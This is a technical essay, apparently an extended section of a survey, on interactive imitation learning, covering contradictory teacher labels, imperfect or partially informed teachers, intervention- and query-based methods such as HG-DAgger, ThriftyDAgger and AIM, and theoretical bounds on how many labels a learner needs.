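But the proof for exact costs uses the numbers only to determine which branch has the lower cost, and the label "left" would give the same information. The exponential gap is therefore between learning with a good teacher and learning from reward alone, and it doesn't show that learning from costs is faster than learning from labels.

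### Between a label and a reward

*On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* treats labels and costs as two forms of the same feedback. A label penalizes every wrong action equally, while the teacher's advantage gives each action its own penalty. Cost-to-go reflects an action's consequences, as a reward does, but it already includes future costs, so the learner only has to choose the action with the lowest cost in its current state. The learner therefore can't gain by circling, whereas the robot near the charging dock could because it added up praise.

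Cost-to-go assumes the teacher's future behaviour, so how well it guides the learner depends on how good the teacher is. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) shows that the learner can plan fewer steps ahead when its estimate of the teacher's cost-to-go is close to the optimal cost-to-go. With a poor estimate, it has to plan further ahead, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The teachers in the experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues were all programs. A person could supply cost-to-go by taking over and finishing the run, but each takeover yields only one example. It would be easier for a person to grade mistakes as, say, minor, serious or disastrous. Ross and Bagnell allow the teacher to provide costs directly, and suggest that even a crude estimate may help.

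The designer would still have to convert the grades into costs. In the two-state example, the robot chooses correctly only if an error in B counts more than ten times as much as an error in A. On a five-point scale, the teacher might give the error in A a 1 and the error in B a 5. If the designer used these grades directly as costs, the total would be 10 for always going right and 5 for always going left, so the robot would still hit the cabinet. Costs of 1, 10 and 100 for the three grades would correct this if the teacher called the error in A minor and the error in B disastrous.

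Teachers might also grade the wrong thing. They have to judge how much worse a mistake would make the outcome if a competent driver took over immediately afterwards. In MacGlashan and colleagues' study, people's scores for the same step depended on how the dog had behaved before, and severity grades could shift in the same way.

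## Labels that contradict each other

Suppose the delivery robot has collected a hundred labels for one junction, of which 70 say "right" and 30 say "left". What it should do depends on why the labels disagree. There are four common reasons:

- The teacher made slips, such as pressing the wrong key.
- The teacher's view changed, so the labels follow two different standards.
- Both exits are good, and the teacher varies between them or several teachers have different preferences.
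- The teacher could see something that the robot couldn't, such as a box blocking one exit.

Random slips average out over many labels. If each label is independently correct with probability 0.8, the majority of seven labels is correct about 97% of the time. In the other three cases, more labels may only give the robot a more precise estimate of the 70–30 split, which isn't enough to determine where it should go.

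### Counting slips

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian et al., 2013) proposed Advise, an algorithm that weighs contradictory labels against each other. Advise relies on the teacher's consistency, C, the probability that a label agrees with what the teacher believes is the right action.

Suppose an action in some state has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. The probability of these labels is proportional to C^r·(1−C)^w if the action is right, and to (1−C)^r·C^w if it is wrong. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, cancelling the common factors gives

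```
P(action is right) = C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ ),   where Δ = r − w
```

With Δ = 2, the probability is 0.94 at C = 0.8 but only 0.60 at C = 0.55. A teacher with C = 0.55 has to give 14 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones before the probability reaches 0.94.

Advise uses only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels, so 12 "right" labels and 10 "wrong" ones have the same effect as two "right" labels alone. But a teacher whose labels are correct 80% of the time (C = 0.8) would rarely produce such an even split. When a split like this appears, either C is set too high or the labels disagree for some reason other than random mistakes, and Advise cannot detect this.

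Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has only one right action, so evidence for one action counts against the others. Each action gets a weight proportional to (C/(1−C))^Δ, where C is the probability that a label is correct and Δ is the number of "right" labels the action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. The learner multiplies each weight by the probability that its own policy, learned from practice, gives that action, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

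For example, practice might lead the robot to turn left with probability 0.3, go straight with probability 0.5 and turn right with probability 0.2. If turning right has Δ = 2 and the other exits have no labels, the weights at C = 0.8 are 1, 1 and 16. Multiplying the probabilities by these weights gives 0.3, 0.5 and 3.2, so the robot turns right 80% of the time. At C = 0.55, the same labels raise the probability of turning right only from 20% to 27%.

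### Advise in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that convert each label into a number. Reward shaping adds the number to the game's reward. Action biasing adds it to an action's estimated value, but only when the learner is choosing what to do. Control sharing sometimes takes the action with the best feedback and otherwise follows the learner's own policy.

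The table gives total reward over 300 games relative to the same learner without a teacher. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means the feedback did harm. Each cell gives the score for Pac-Man, then Frogger. L is the probability that the teacher labels an action at all.

| Feedback | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
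| Rare (L = 0.1, C = 1) | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.05 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Nearly random (L = 1, C = 0.55) | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −0.47 / 0.00 | −2.87 / −0.32 |

Two headings in the paper's results table don't match the settings beneath them. "Reduced consistency" appears above C = 1.0 and "reduced frequency" above C = 0.55, but the text and the learning curves pair them the other way round. According to the text, the rival methods did worst with inconsistent feedback. The headings are therefore almost certainly right and the settings swapped, so the table here switches the settings back.

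When the labels were nearly random, Advise largely ignored them. In Pac-Man, the other methods hurt performance. Reward shaping and action biasing counted each label as 100 points, while eating a food pellet earned only 10.

Advise scored lower than action biasing in Pac-Man with moderate feedback (0.13 versus 0.25). Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gave the labels too much influence, but that this happened to help because labels were frequent. This explanation fits another of their tests, in which Advise learned faster from the same moderate feedback with C set to 1.0 than with the true value of 0.8. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

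The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because Advise always received the correct C, while the researchers tuned the rival methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings in the other cases. The teacher was a program that followed a person's hand-labelled answers, with errors added at random. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers took 10 points off the reward for all but one of them, so that only one was right. The Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues later showed that policy shaping can also work with labels from people.

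### When nobody knows C

A designer rarely knows how consistent a teacher is. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) extends Advise to estimate C for each of several teachers during training. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez tested a later version in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The learner starts with the policy it has learned from its own practice. It estimates which actions are right, uses those estimates to estimate how reliable each teacher is, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

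In a small Pac-Man game, a learner that always assumed C = 0.8 did badly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. A learner that estimated C did well at every value. The best result came from assuming 0.8 when that was the true value, so estimating C worked less well than assuming the correct value from the start.

Even a teacher with C = 0.2 is useful, because "wrong" from someone who is usually mistaken is evidence in favour of the action. But the learner can't always tell from one teacher's labels that the teacher is usually mistaken. At a junction with two exits, a teacher who means "left" and is wrong 80% of the time gives the same labels as one who means "right" and is correct 80% of the time. The learner needs practice or other teachers to tell them apart. These teachers were also simulated, and each made random errors at a fixed rate.

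### The same teacher, asked again

Advise gives old and new labels equal weight, so it adapts slowly if the teacher's standard changes. Such changes are likely in practice, as the dog-training study by MacGlashan and colleagues showed. After ten "right" labels under the old standard, the teacher has to give ten "wrong" ones just to cancel them out. The learner could discard old labels, but it would then have fewer to average out the teacher's mistakes.

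Teachers can also give different labels depending on how a system collects them. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, asked ten people to train a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each person first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then extended this data in two ways, in varying order. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, they labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts, as in DAgger, by watching each attempt at half speed and using a mouse to indicate what the robot should have done. Robots trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained partly on these labels.

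The states may explain part of this gap, because the robot's mistakes led to situations that required complicated recoveries. But the labels were also poor. Five participants drove the robot and then tried to reproduce their own controls in the labelling interface. The correlation between the original and reproduced controls was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out, so a person's labels did not reliably predict how that person would drive.

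In a simulated grid world, Laskey and colleagues replaced labels with random ones 30% of the time, and both methods still matched the teacher with enough data. The people's errors may have been less random, or 60 attempts may have been too few to average them out.

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) attribute part of the difficulty to the lag that people perceive when they steer without being in control. In their method, the teacher takes over when the learner gets into trouble, and only the teacher's actions during these interventions become labels. The method did better than DAgger and behavioral cloning in simulated and real driving.

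### Two ways round an obstacle

Sometimes labels disagree even though all of them are correct. Suppose the robot is heading for a pillar, and half the labels are 20° left and the other half 20° right. A policy that outputs a single angle and minimises squared error will steer straight into the pillar, because the average loss for going straight is 400, compared with 800 for either correct angle. COACH would do much the same, because its steps shrink when teachers correct it in opposite directions.

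A policy that gives each action its own probability avoids this. With the usual loss, −log π(a\*|s), it learns to swerve left half the time and right half the time. But the policy must be able to represent two separate peaks, because if it can represent only one preferred angle plus random noise, that angle is still 0°. In *GrOMP*, van den Bogert, Linkowski and Fazeli (2025) credit diffusion policies with solving this problem in robotics. These policies start from random noise and refine it into a movement. Different starting noise can lead to different routes, so the robot then has to stick to the side it has picked.

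Advise can lose information when teachers prefer different good actions. If one teacher labels the left exit "correct" and the right exit "wrong", and another does the reverse, both exits end up with Δ = 0, the same as a third exit that neither teacher would take. Any-label learning could keep both good exits if the learner stored each teacher's preferred action as acceptable and ignored the "wrong" labels that only express a preference.

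### Several imperfect teachers

With several teachers, it is also unclear what the learner should aim for, whereas a learner with one teacher can at least try to match that teacher's performance. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) point out in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* that imperfect teachers may give conflicting advice in the same state.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *MEGA-DAgger*, resolve conflicts by scoring the labels. Their learner drives a simulated racing car and has to overtake an opponent. Five teachers take turns supervising it and intervene when necessary. The method then cleans their labels in two steps:

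1. A safety filter ends the run if the car gets dangerously close to an obstacle, and deletes the 70 steps before that point, since the mistake probably began earlier.
2. The method groups states with very similar sensor readings. In each group, it finds the label with the best combined score for safety and speed, and overwrites the others with it.

The trained learner collided in 21% of races and overtook in 78%. Its teachers averaged 35% and 65%, and the best of them collided in 29% and overtook in 71%. The learner could outperform them all because they tended to crash in different parts of the track. Li, Mueller and colleagues (2018) used a similar idea for simulated driving and drone racing, with a learner that selects the best behaviour from several imperfect teachers.

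The filter seems to have mattered more than the conflict resolution. MEGA-DAgger improved on HG-DAgger by about 45% on average, but by only about 15% when HG-DAgger used the same filter. Performance also declined after about 300 of the 1,000 training runs, perhaps because bad labels that passed the filter kept accumulating.

The five teachers were copies of one program that reversed its steering at random, so their disagreements were more like slips than differences in style. The scores also used the car's speed and its distance from obstacles, which the labels didn't contain. This works for racing, where safety and progress are easy to measure, but without such a measure the learner could only count the teachers' votes.

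### A teacher who sees more than the learner

The hundred labels at the junction could also come from a teacher who labels every case correctly but sees boxes that the robot's camera can't. This teacher said "right" in the 70 cases where a box blocked the left exit and "left" in the 30 where a box blocked the right exit.

A learner that minimises −log π(a\*|s) will turn right 70% of the time and left 30% of the time. It will run into the box in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases. Always turning right would reduce this to 30%, and stopping to look round the corner might reduce it to zero. But none of the labels is "stop and look", because the teacher never needs to do that.

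Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that whenever several states look the same to the learner, the best it can do by imitation is to average the teacher's policy over those states. They call the resulting difference between teacher and learner the imitation gap.

The gap can slow the learner down even when nothing dangerous happens. In one of their examples, a goal lies at either end of a corridor, ten steps from the start. The teacher knows which end, but the learner can see only one step ahead. A sensible learner would walk to one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there. A learner that imitates the teacher goes left or right at random at each step until an end comes into view, which takes 81 steps on average instead of the 9 it would take walking straight.

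Their remedy, ADVISOR, imitates the teacher only where imitation is possible, and otherwise learns from the environment's reward:

1. An auxiliary policy, which sees only what the learner sees, learns purely by imitation.
2. In each state, the method measures the distance d between the teacher's policy and the auxiliary policy.
3. It gives the imitation loss a weight of w = e^(−αd) and the reward loss a weight of 1 − w, where α is a constant that the designer chooses.

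If the teacher always picks one action and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), then w = p^α, where p is the auxiliary policy's probability for that action. With α = 4, an action that the auxiliary policy predicts with 99% probability gets a weight of 0.96. At the junction, the weight is 0.24 for "right" and 0.008 for "left", so the reward largely determines what the robot learns.

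Weihs and colleagues tested this in a game with several doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code. Of the others, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. A learner that copies the teacher picks at random among the doors that don't need a code, and its average reward is negative. ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible average for a learner that can't tell those doors apart. Pure imitation scored −0.59, and fixed or sequential mixtures of imitation and reward reached −0.17 at best.

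The researchers designed this game to show the gap, so its results give little indication of how common the problem is. On a standard task of navigating through realistic buildings, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of runs, compared with 79.0% for reward alone and 76.7% for imitation alone. On another standard task, finding a named object, reward alone did slightly better than ADVISOR, succeeding in 31.6% of runs compared with 29.9%.

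ADVISOR also helped when the teacher gave random labels near the goal. In a maze with lava, it scored 0.94 out of 1, while pure imitation scored 0.02. More labels could not have fixed pure imitation, because averaging random labels gives a random policy. Labeling mistakes average out only if the right action remains the most common label.

### Teachers that a learner can copy

Another approach is to change the teacher. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) trains a teacher that uses its extra information but stays close to what the learner can imitate. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) restricts what the teacher can use. It learns to encode the teacher's and the learner's observations in a shared format. Training pulls the two encodings of the same state together and pushes encodings of different states apart, so they tend to keep only information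 available to both. The teacher learns from reward using only these encodings, and the learner then applies the same policy to its own observations.

The reward must not influence the code. Otherwise, training would put the teacher's private information back into the code, because that information raises the teacher's score. RAIL did better than strong alternatives in several simulated environments, but it only works for teachers that a designer can train, and a person who has seen the box can't easily ignore it.

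The same problem arises when a language model learns from a copy of itself that has also read the solution. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that the learner's best option is again to average over what it can't see. They also calculate the loss that training can't remove, which equals the information the teacher's action carries about the hidden material beyond what the learner already knows. At the junction, this loss is 0.61.

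The size of the gap depended on where the teacher gave its labels. Hossain and colleagues cut off a small model's attempts at mathematics problems and let the teacher or the learner finish them. For attempts that had failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the learner 37%. For attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The reasoning behind DAgger favors labels in the states that follow a mistake, but those were the states where the teacher relied most on information the learner didn't have.

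When the researchers trained mainly on attempts with a correct final answer, the largest model gained about 3 percentage points more than with standard self-distillation. The hidden information may not explain all of this gain, since most of the other attempts had run out of space before giving any answer.

### What contradictions do to a reward learner

Suppose a learner treats "right" as +1 and "wrong" as −1, and each label is correct with probability C. With C = 0.8, a right action receives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and a wrong one receives −0.6. With C = 0.55, the averages shrink to 0.1 and −0.1. Incorrect labels therefore weaken the average feedback without changing which action looks best. However, a few early incorrect labels can outweigh everything else, especially if the designer has given each label a large value.

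Uneven errors are worse, because a reward learner adds up feedback over time. In the charging-dock example, a scolding of −1 for each retreat stopped the robot from circling. A teacher who misses half the retreats gives an average of only −0.5 per retreat, so the robot starts circling again. Griffith and colleagues saw similar loops with reward shaping when labels were rare or inconsistent. In Pac-Man, the learner moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost approached.

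Combining several teachers can make such rewards more reliable. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) weights each teacher's feedback by an estimate of how trustworthy that teacher is, and recovers the correct reward more accurately than majority voting. The weighting helps when some teachers are less reliable than others, but it can't correct a mistake they all share.

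Reward is more robust than critique when it measures results and the teachers disagree only about how to achieve them. A reward for getting past the pillar is the same whichever side the robot chooses, so there are no conflicting labels to average. Reward also handles hidden information better. At the junction, a robot that is penalized for hitting the box can learn that stopping to look is worthwhile. It wouldn't learn this from the praise of a teacher who can see the box and calls stopping "wrong".

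The learner still has to find the behaviour that earns the reward. In the game with the doors, the reward favoured the door with the code, while the labels favoured the others. But the learner trained on reward alone scored 0, as one would expect if it avoided the risky doors and never found the code.

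## Labels concentrated on a few states

A person who watches a robot for an hour will not judge every action. Most people step in when they notice trouble, so their labels come mainly from a few kinds of state. This saves effort but changes what the learner can infer from the labels.

### What selective labelling does to the data

Suppose the delivery robot drives straight through a doorway 100 times. In five runs, a trolley sticks out behind the door frame, where the robot's camera can't see it, and the robot should have steered left. If the teacher labels every run, the robot gets 95 labels for "straight on" and five for "left". If the teacher steps in only when the robot is about to hit the trolley, all five labels are "left". A robot trained on these alone will steer left every time, although every label is correct. More labels of the same kind won't help, because the teacher gives one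 only when the robot is wrong.

Selective labels can also miss the start of a mistake. If the robot drifts for two seconds before the teacher notices, the first label comes from a state close to the wall. The robot then learns how to get away from the wall, but not how to avoid drifting towards it.

It is again unclear what the teacher's silence means during the 95 uneventful passes. If the learner ignores these passes, it loses the evidence that driving straight on is usually right, but if it treats them as approved, it may train on mistakes that nobody noticed.

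### When the teacher decides

HG-DAgger collects new labels only when the teacher takes over, so the teacher chooses which states are labelled. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. They first trained a policy by behaviour cloning on 10,000 labels, then ran five rounds of up to 2,000 new labels each. Takeovers supplied almost half of the final data. The first 10,000 labels came from ordinary driving, which protects against the doorway problem.

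On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little data for firm conclusions.

Takeovers also indicate which states the teacher considers dangerous. The learner in HG-DAgger consists of several neural networks, and its "doubt" measures how much their outputs vary. The method records the doubt at every takeover and sets a risk threshold, τ, at the mean of the last quarter of these values, because later values come from a learner closer to the finished one. In simulation, the trained learner collided 12 times as often per metre and left the road 20 times as often when it started in states with doubt above τ as when it started in states with doubt below τ.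 Kelly and colleagues used τ only to assess the finished policy, not to decide who should drive.

In *RoboCopilot*, Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) taught a two-armed robot with HG-DAgger. The teacher's controls moved with the robot, which made it easy to take over at any moment. After 20 runs of a part-transport task, the robot succeeded 91.7% of the time if its network was retrained from scratch on all the data, and 75.0% if the network had only been updated along the way. A robot trained on 20 full demonstrations succeeded 58.3% of the time, even though the teacher had controlled it for more steps. The success rates for this task are all multiples of one twelfth, so there may have been only a dozen trials per policy.

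### When the learner asks

HG-DAgger requires the teacher to watch constantly, which is impractical for someone in charge of several robots. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, had the learner ask for help instead. It asks if a state is novel or risky:

- Novelty is the variance of the actions proposed by several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data.
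- Risk is 1 minus the estimated probability that the learner will complete the task from there, with later success discounted.

Risk matters because a state can be familiar and still difficult. For example, a robot threading a ring over a peg reaches the peg in every run, but a small error there ruins the attempt.

The designer sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the method places each threshold so that only that share of visited states exceeds it. Control returns to the learner when its action is close to the teacher's and its risk is below the median.

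Hoque and colleagues tested these rules on the ring task in simulation, starting from 30 demonstrations. In two earlier methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the learner requests help when it predicts that its action will differ from the teacher's.

| Method | Teacher actions per successful training run | Successes in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 19.8 | 24 |
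| LazyDAgger | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 7.8 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 35.1 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger used more than twice as many teacher actions per successful run as HG-DAgger, so some of its lead may come from having more labels. But more labels can't be the whole explanation, since the risk-only version also used more labels than HG-DAgger and did worse. When a real robot routed a cable around four pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of teaching. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 tests and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

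The evidence that ThriftyDAgger saves attention is stronger. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and people took over 7.9 times, compared with 5.1 tasks and 10.6 takeovers with HG-DAgger. People also had time to play a memory card game during the ThriftyDAgger sessions.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that variance is a poor guide to when a teacher would step in. In one driving simulation, it did not trigger a request for help when a car ahead turned suddenly, but did on a bend the learner could already handle.

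Their method, AIM, learns a score for how likely the teacher is to intervene. In each state the teacher has labelled, training pushes the score of the teacher's action towards −1. It also pushes the score of the learner's current action towards +1 if the two actions differ by more than a set amount. A second loss carries high scores back to earlier steps, so the learner can request help before it makes a mistake. The learner requests help when the score of its current action is in the top 5% for the states it has visited. Once it acts like the teacher in a labelled state, training stops pushing the score towards +1, so the learner should stop requesting help there.

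Each method had a budget of 2,000 steps of the teacher's time. AIM completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 61% for HG-DAgger and 84% for the teacher itself. Without the second loss, AIM completed only 57%. Every step the teacher watched counted towards the budget, so HG-DAgger received only about 900 labels, while AIM received 1,900. The comparison between them therefore reflects how each method used the teacher's attention rather than the quality of the labels. ThriftyDAgger received 2,000 labels, so comparing AIM with it is a fairer test of how well AIM chose its states.

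In a maze of four rooms, AIM succeeded 63% of the time with about 400 labels, and ThriftyDAgger succeeded 42% of the time with 2,000. In all these tests, a neural network served as the teacher. It could give a label in any state without getting tired or distracted, so the results don't show how well AIM would work with human teachers.

A learner that chooses its own questions may also never discover the mistakes it is confident about. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the robot show the teacher its planned action on a random 20% of occasions, as well as when it is uncertain. The teacher either approves the plan or supplies a better one. An approved plan goes into the training data as an explicit "good" label, which removes some of the ambiguity of silence.

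The designer can choose a target sensitivity, which is the share of bad plans that the teacher sees before the robot acts. From the plans the teacher has judged, the method estimates how the chance of failure depends on the robot's uncertainty, and sets the threshold for asking accordingly. If the threshold catches a share σ of bad plans and the robot also asks at random with probability p, the total sensitivity is

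```
σ + p·(1 − σ)
```

With p = 0.2, random questions catch a fifth of the bad plans that the threshold misses, so the threshold has to catch 87.5% of bad plans to reach a target of 0.9.

The method kept sensitivity close to 0.9 on simulated tabletop tasks. After 300 demonstrations, it did at least as well as ThriftyDAgger and SafeDAgger, and the teacher supplied fewer actions, partly because wrong plans could be reused. If the robot reaches for a mug when told to pick up a block, the teacher can store the plan as a correct response to "pick up the mug". Reusing plans this way also helped the robot handle objects that never appeared in its training commands. When a real robot learned to insert bolts into a model engine, most of its later training examples were plans the teacher only had to approve.

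Asking for approval works for decisions the teacher has time to inspect, such as where to grip a bolt. It would not work for steering a car, where the next action is due in a fraction of a second.

### What to do with the steps around a takeover

HG-DAgger discards all the steps the learner took on its own. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes Intervention Weighted Regression, which keeps these steps as training examples but gives human takeovers more weight.

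At the doorway, this means training on 95 passes in which the robot went straight on and five corrections to the left. Without extra weight, the five corrections have little influence. If the designer gives both groups the same total weight, each correction counts 19 times as much as an ordinary pass. That weighting would be right if hitting the trolley were 19 times as bad as a needless swerve. The weight therefore acts as an estimate of how much worse one mistake is than the other, even if the designer chose it only to balance the data.

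Training data that keeps the learner's own steps also keeps its mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, put the typical delay between the start of a mistake and the user's reaction at one to two seconds. For a robot that acts ten times a second, this adds 10 to 20 suspect actions to the training data at every takeover. To limit the effect of such actions, *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) divides the data into demonstrations, takeovers, the steps just before a takeover and the learner's other steps, and minimises the influence of the steps just before a takeover. MEGA-DAgger's safety filter deletes the steps before a near-collision for the same reason.

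Deleting these steps removes bad examples, but the data still doesn't show the robot how to avoid the mistake. The takeover only shows it how to recover. OLAF, a system by Liu, Chen and colleagues, tries to supply the missing examples. The user stops the robot and types what it should have done, such as "move to your left". A language model then picks the simple movement that best matches the correction, and OLAF relabels all the steps in the last moments before the stop with that movement. This raised the success rate by 20.0% on average over several simulated and real tasks, and by 17.8% when users gave only verbal corrections.

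*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that a long takeover may also carry the system far from the states the learner would reach by itself. If the teacher takes over near the wall and drives the robot to its destination, only the first few labels show how to recover. The rest are ordinary demonstrations, with the weakness that DAgger was meant to fix.

The paper's remedy is to create extra examples around each recorded takeover. The method estimates how far the learner typically strays from the teacher's path, generates states at about that distance, and labels each with a movement back to the path. In a test where a simulated arm had to reach past obstacles and the teacher was a planning program, behaviour cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. HG-DAgger reached 87.3% after five rounds, and HG-DAgger with the extra examples reached 89.3%. Random disturbances of a fixed size did equally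 well when the researchers picked the best size afterwards, so the estimate's main benefit is avoiding a search for the right size.

### The price of one labelled state

These methods choose different states, but the experiments don't establish how much a single label helps the learner. Li and Zhang answer this question for STAGGER, a simple version of DAgger. In each round, the learner completes a run, the algorithm picks one state from it at random, and the teacher gives the right action for that state. The learner updates its policy before starting another run.

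The guarantee uses these quantities:

- H is the number of steps in a run (called T in earlier sections).
- N is the number of states the teacher labels.
- B is the number of policies the learner chooses from, one of which is the teacher's.
- R is the highest total reward a run can earn, with 0 as the lowest.
- μ is the most value that one wrong action can lose if the teacher acts from then on. It is the recovery cost, u, measured in reward.
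- C is the price of labelling one of the learner's states, relative to the price of one step of a demonstration. Li and Zhang assume it is at least 1.

After N labels, the learner's error rate is roughly log B/N at most. It therefore makes at most about H·log B/N mistakes per run, and each loses at most μ. For the price of N labels, the teacher could instead demonstrate CN steps, or CN/H complete runs. Foster and colleagues' analysis, which counts complete runs, then limits the loss from cloning to roughly R·log B divided by the number of runs. Apart from constants and a term for how certain the guarantee should be, the bounds on lost reward are

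```
STAGGER             μ·H·log B / N
behaviour cloning   R·H·log B / (C·N)
```

STAGGER has the better bound when C is well below R/μ. Suppose a run has 100 steps and can earn a reward of up to 100, a mistake loses at most 2, and there are 1,000 candidate policies. With 2,000 labels, STAGGER's bound is 2 × 100 × ln(1,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.69. If C is 5, so that one label uses as much of the budget as five demonstrated steps, the same budget covers 100 complete demonstrations, and the bound for cloning is 6.9. The two bounds are equal at C = 50. If one mistake can lose the entire reward, μ is 100 and STAGGER's bound rises to 34.5, so demonstrations are the better choice at every value of C that Li and Zhang allow.

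The paper's condition on μ, Q(s,a) − V(s) ≤ μ, has the wrong sign because the paper defines Q and V as the teacher's expected rewards. The difference is therefore what the learner gains by deviating from the teacher, which is never positive if the teacher is optimal. μ could then be zero even beside a cliff, and the bound would imply a perfect learner. The condition should be V(s) − Q(s,a) ≤ μ. The printed version would be correct if Q and V were costs.

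Labelling one state per run has a theoretical advantage over labelling all of them, since the learner can use each answer before it generates the next question. But 2,000 labels require 2,000 runs. Li and Zhang ignore the time and effort that runs take, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a real robot.

The STAGGER experiments used four simulated walking and running tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with trained neural networks as teachers. STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper, than on the harder ones. The theory assumes a limited set of distinct actions, but these tasks have continuous actions, so the results support the idea but do not test the theorem directly.

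### When a few labels are enough

A single label can be enough when the learner has already learned what to do in almost every other state. Li and Zhang construct an example in which a robot drives along the edge of a cliff, where a wrong move sends it over and it can't recover. Now and then it slides onto a safe slope, where a wrong move takes it to a rest area. It stays there for the rest of the run unless it has learned the one action that leads out.

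Demonstrations alone don't solve this, because the teacher never makes a wrong move on the slope and so never visits the rest area. The demonstrations would have to cover almost every state on the slope for a cloned policy to stay out of the rest area. STAGGER alone fails because an untrained learner soon goes over the cliff, so it makes most of its queries at the bottom, where no answer can help.

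Combining demonstrations with labels works much better. Demonstrations teach the robot to drive along the edge, and a label in the rest area teaches it how to get out. In the theoretical version, the combined method matches the teacher with about as many demonstrated steps as there are states, plus a few labels. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, the combined method with 800 demonstrated steps clearly outperformed either source alone for the same total teacher effort. With only 200 demonstrated steps, the robot still had to learn the edge before it could explore the slope safely.

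The example depends on the robot being able to wait in the rest area for help. In a second task in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, a simulated arm had to reach an engine lever through a narrow gap. Most failures were collisions within the first second, so takeovers covered little of what went wrong. After two rounds, HG-DAgger succeeded 58.1% of the time, compared with 58.0% for behaviour cloning.

If there are many difficult states, a few labels can suffice only if the learner can also use each one to infer something about other states. Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022) make this condition precise in *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets*. They assume that the value of every state under the teacher's policy is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner isn't given the weights, but it can explore, observe rewards and return to the state it has just left.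 Without a teacher, the number of steps needed to find a good policy can grow exponentially with d or with the length of the run, even if the best policy's values have this form.

Their algorithm, DELPHI, uses the teacher to rule out wrong weights:

1. The learner considers all the weights that fit the teacher's answers so far, and picks those that predict the highest value for the starting state.
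2. In each state it visits, it looks for an action whose immediate reward plus the predicted value of the next state equals the predicted value of the current state. It tries each action many times to measure this.
3. If it finds such an action, it takes it and continues.
4. If no action fits, the weights must be wrong, because the true weights would fit the teacher's action. The learner asks the teacher what to do and returns to step 1.

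Each answer gives a new linear equation that the true weights satisfy and the rejected weights don't. With d features and exact measurements, there can be at most d + 1 such equations, so ten features require at most 11 questions, regardless of the number of states. When the measurements are estimated from samples, the number of questions grows as d·log(b/ε), where b is a bound on the size of the weights and ε is the acceptable loss in value. The number of questions doesn't depend on the length of the run.

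If the learner completes enough runs without finding a contradiction, it earns roughly the value it predicted. That prediction was at least as high as the teacher's value, because the true weights were always among the candidates. The learner therefore does about as well as the teacher.

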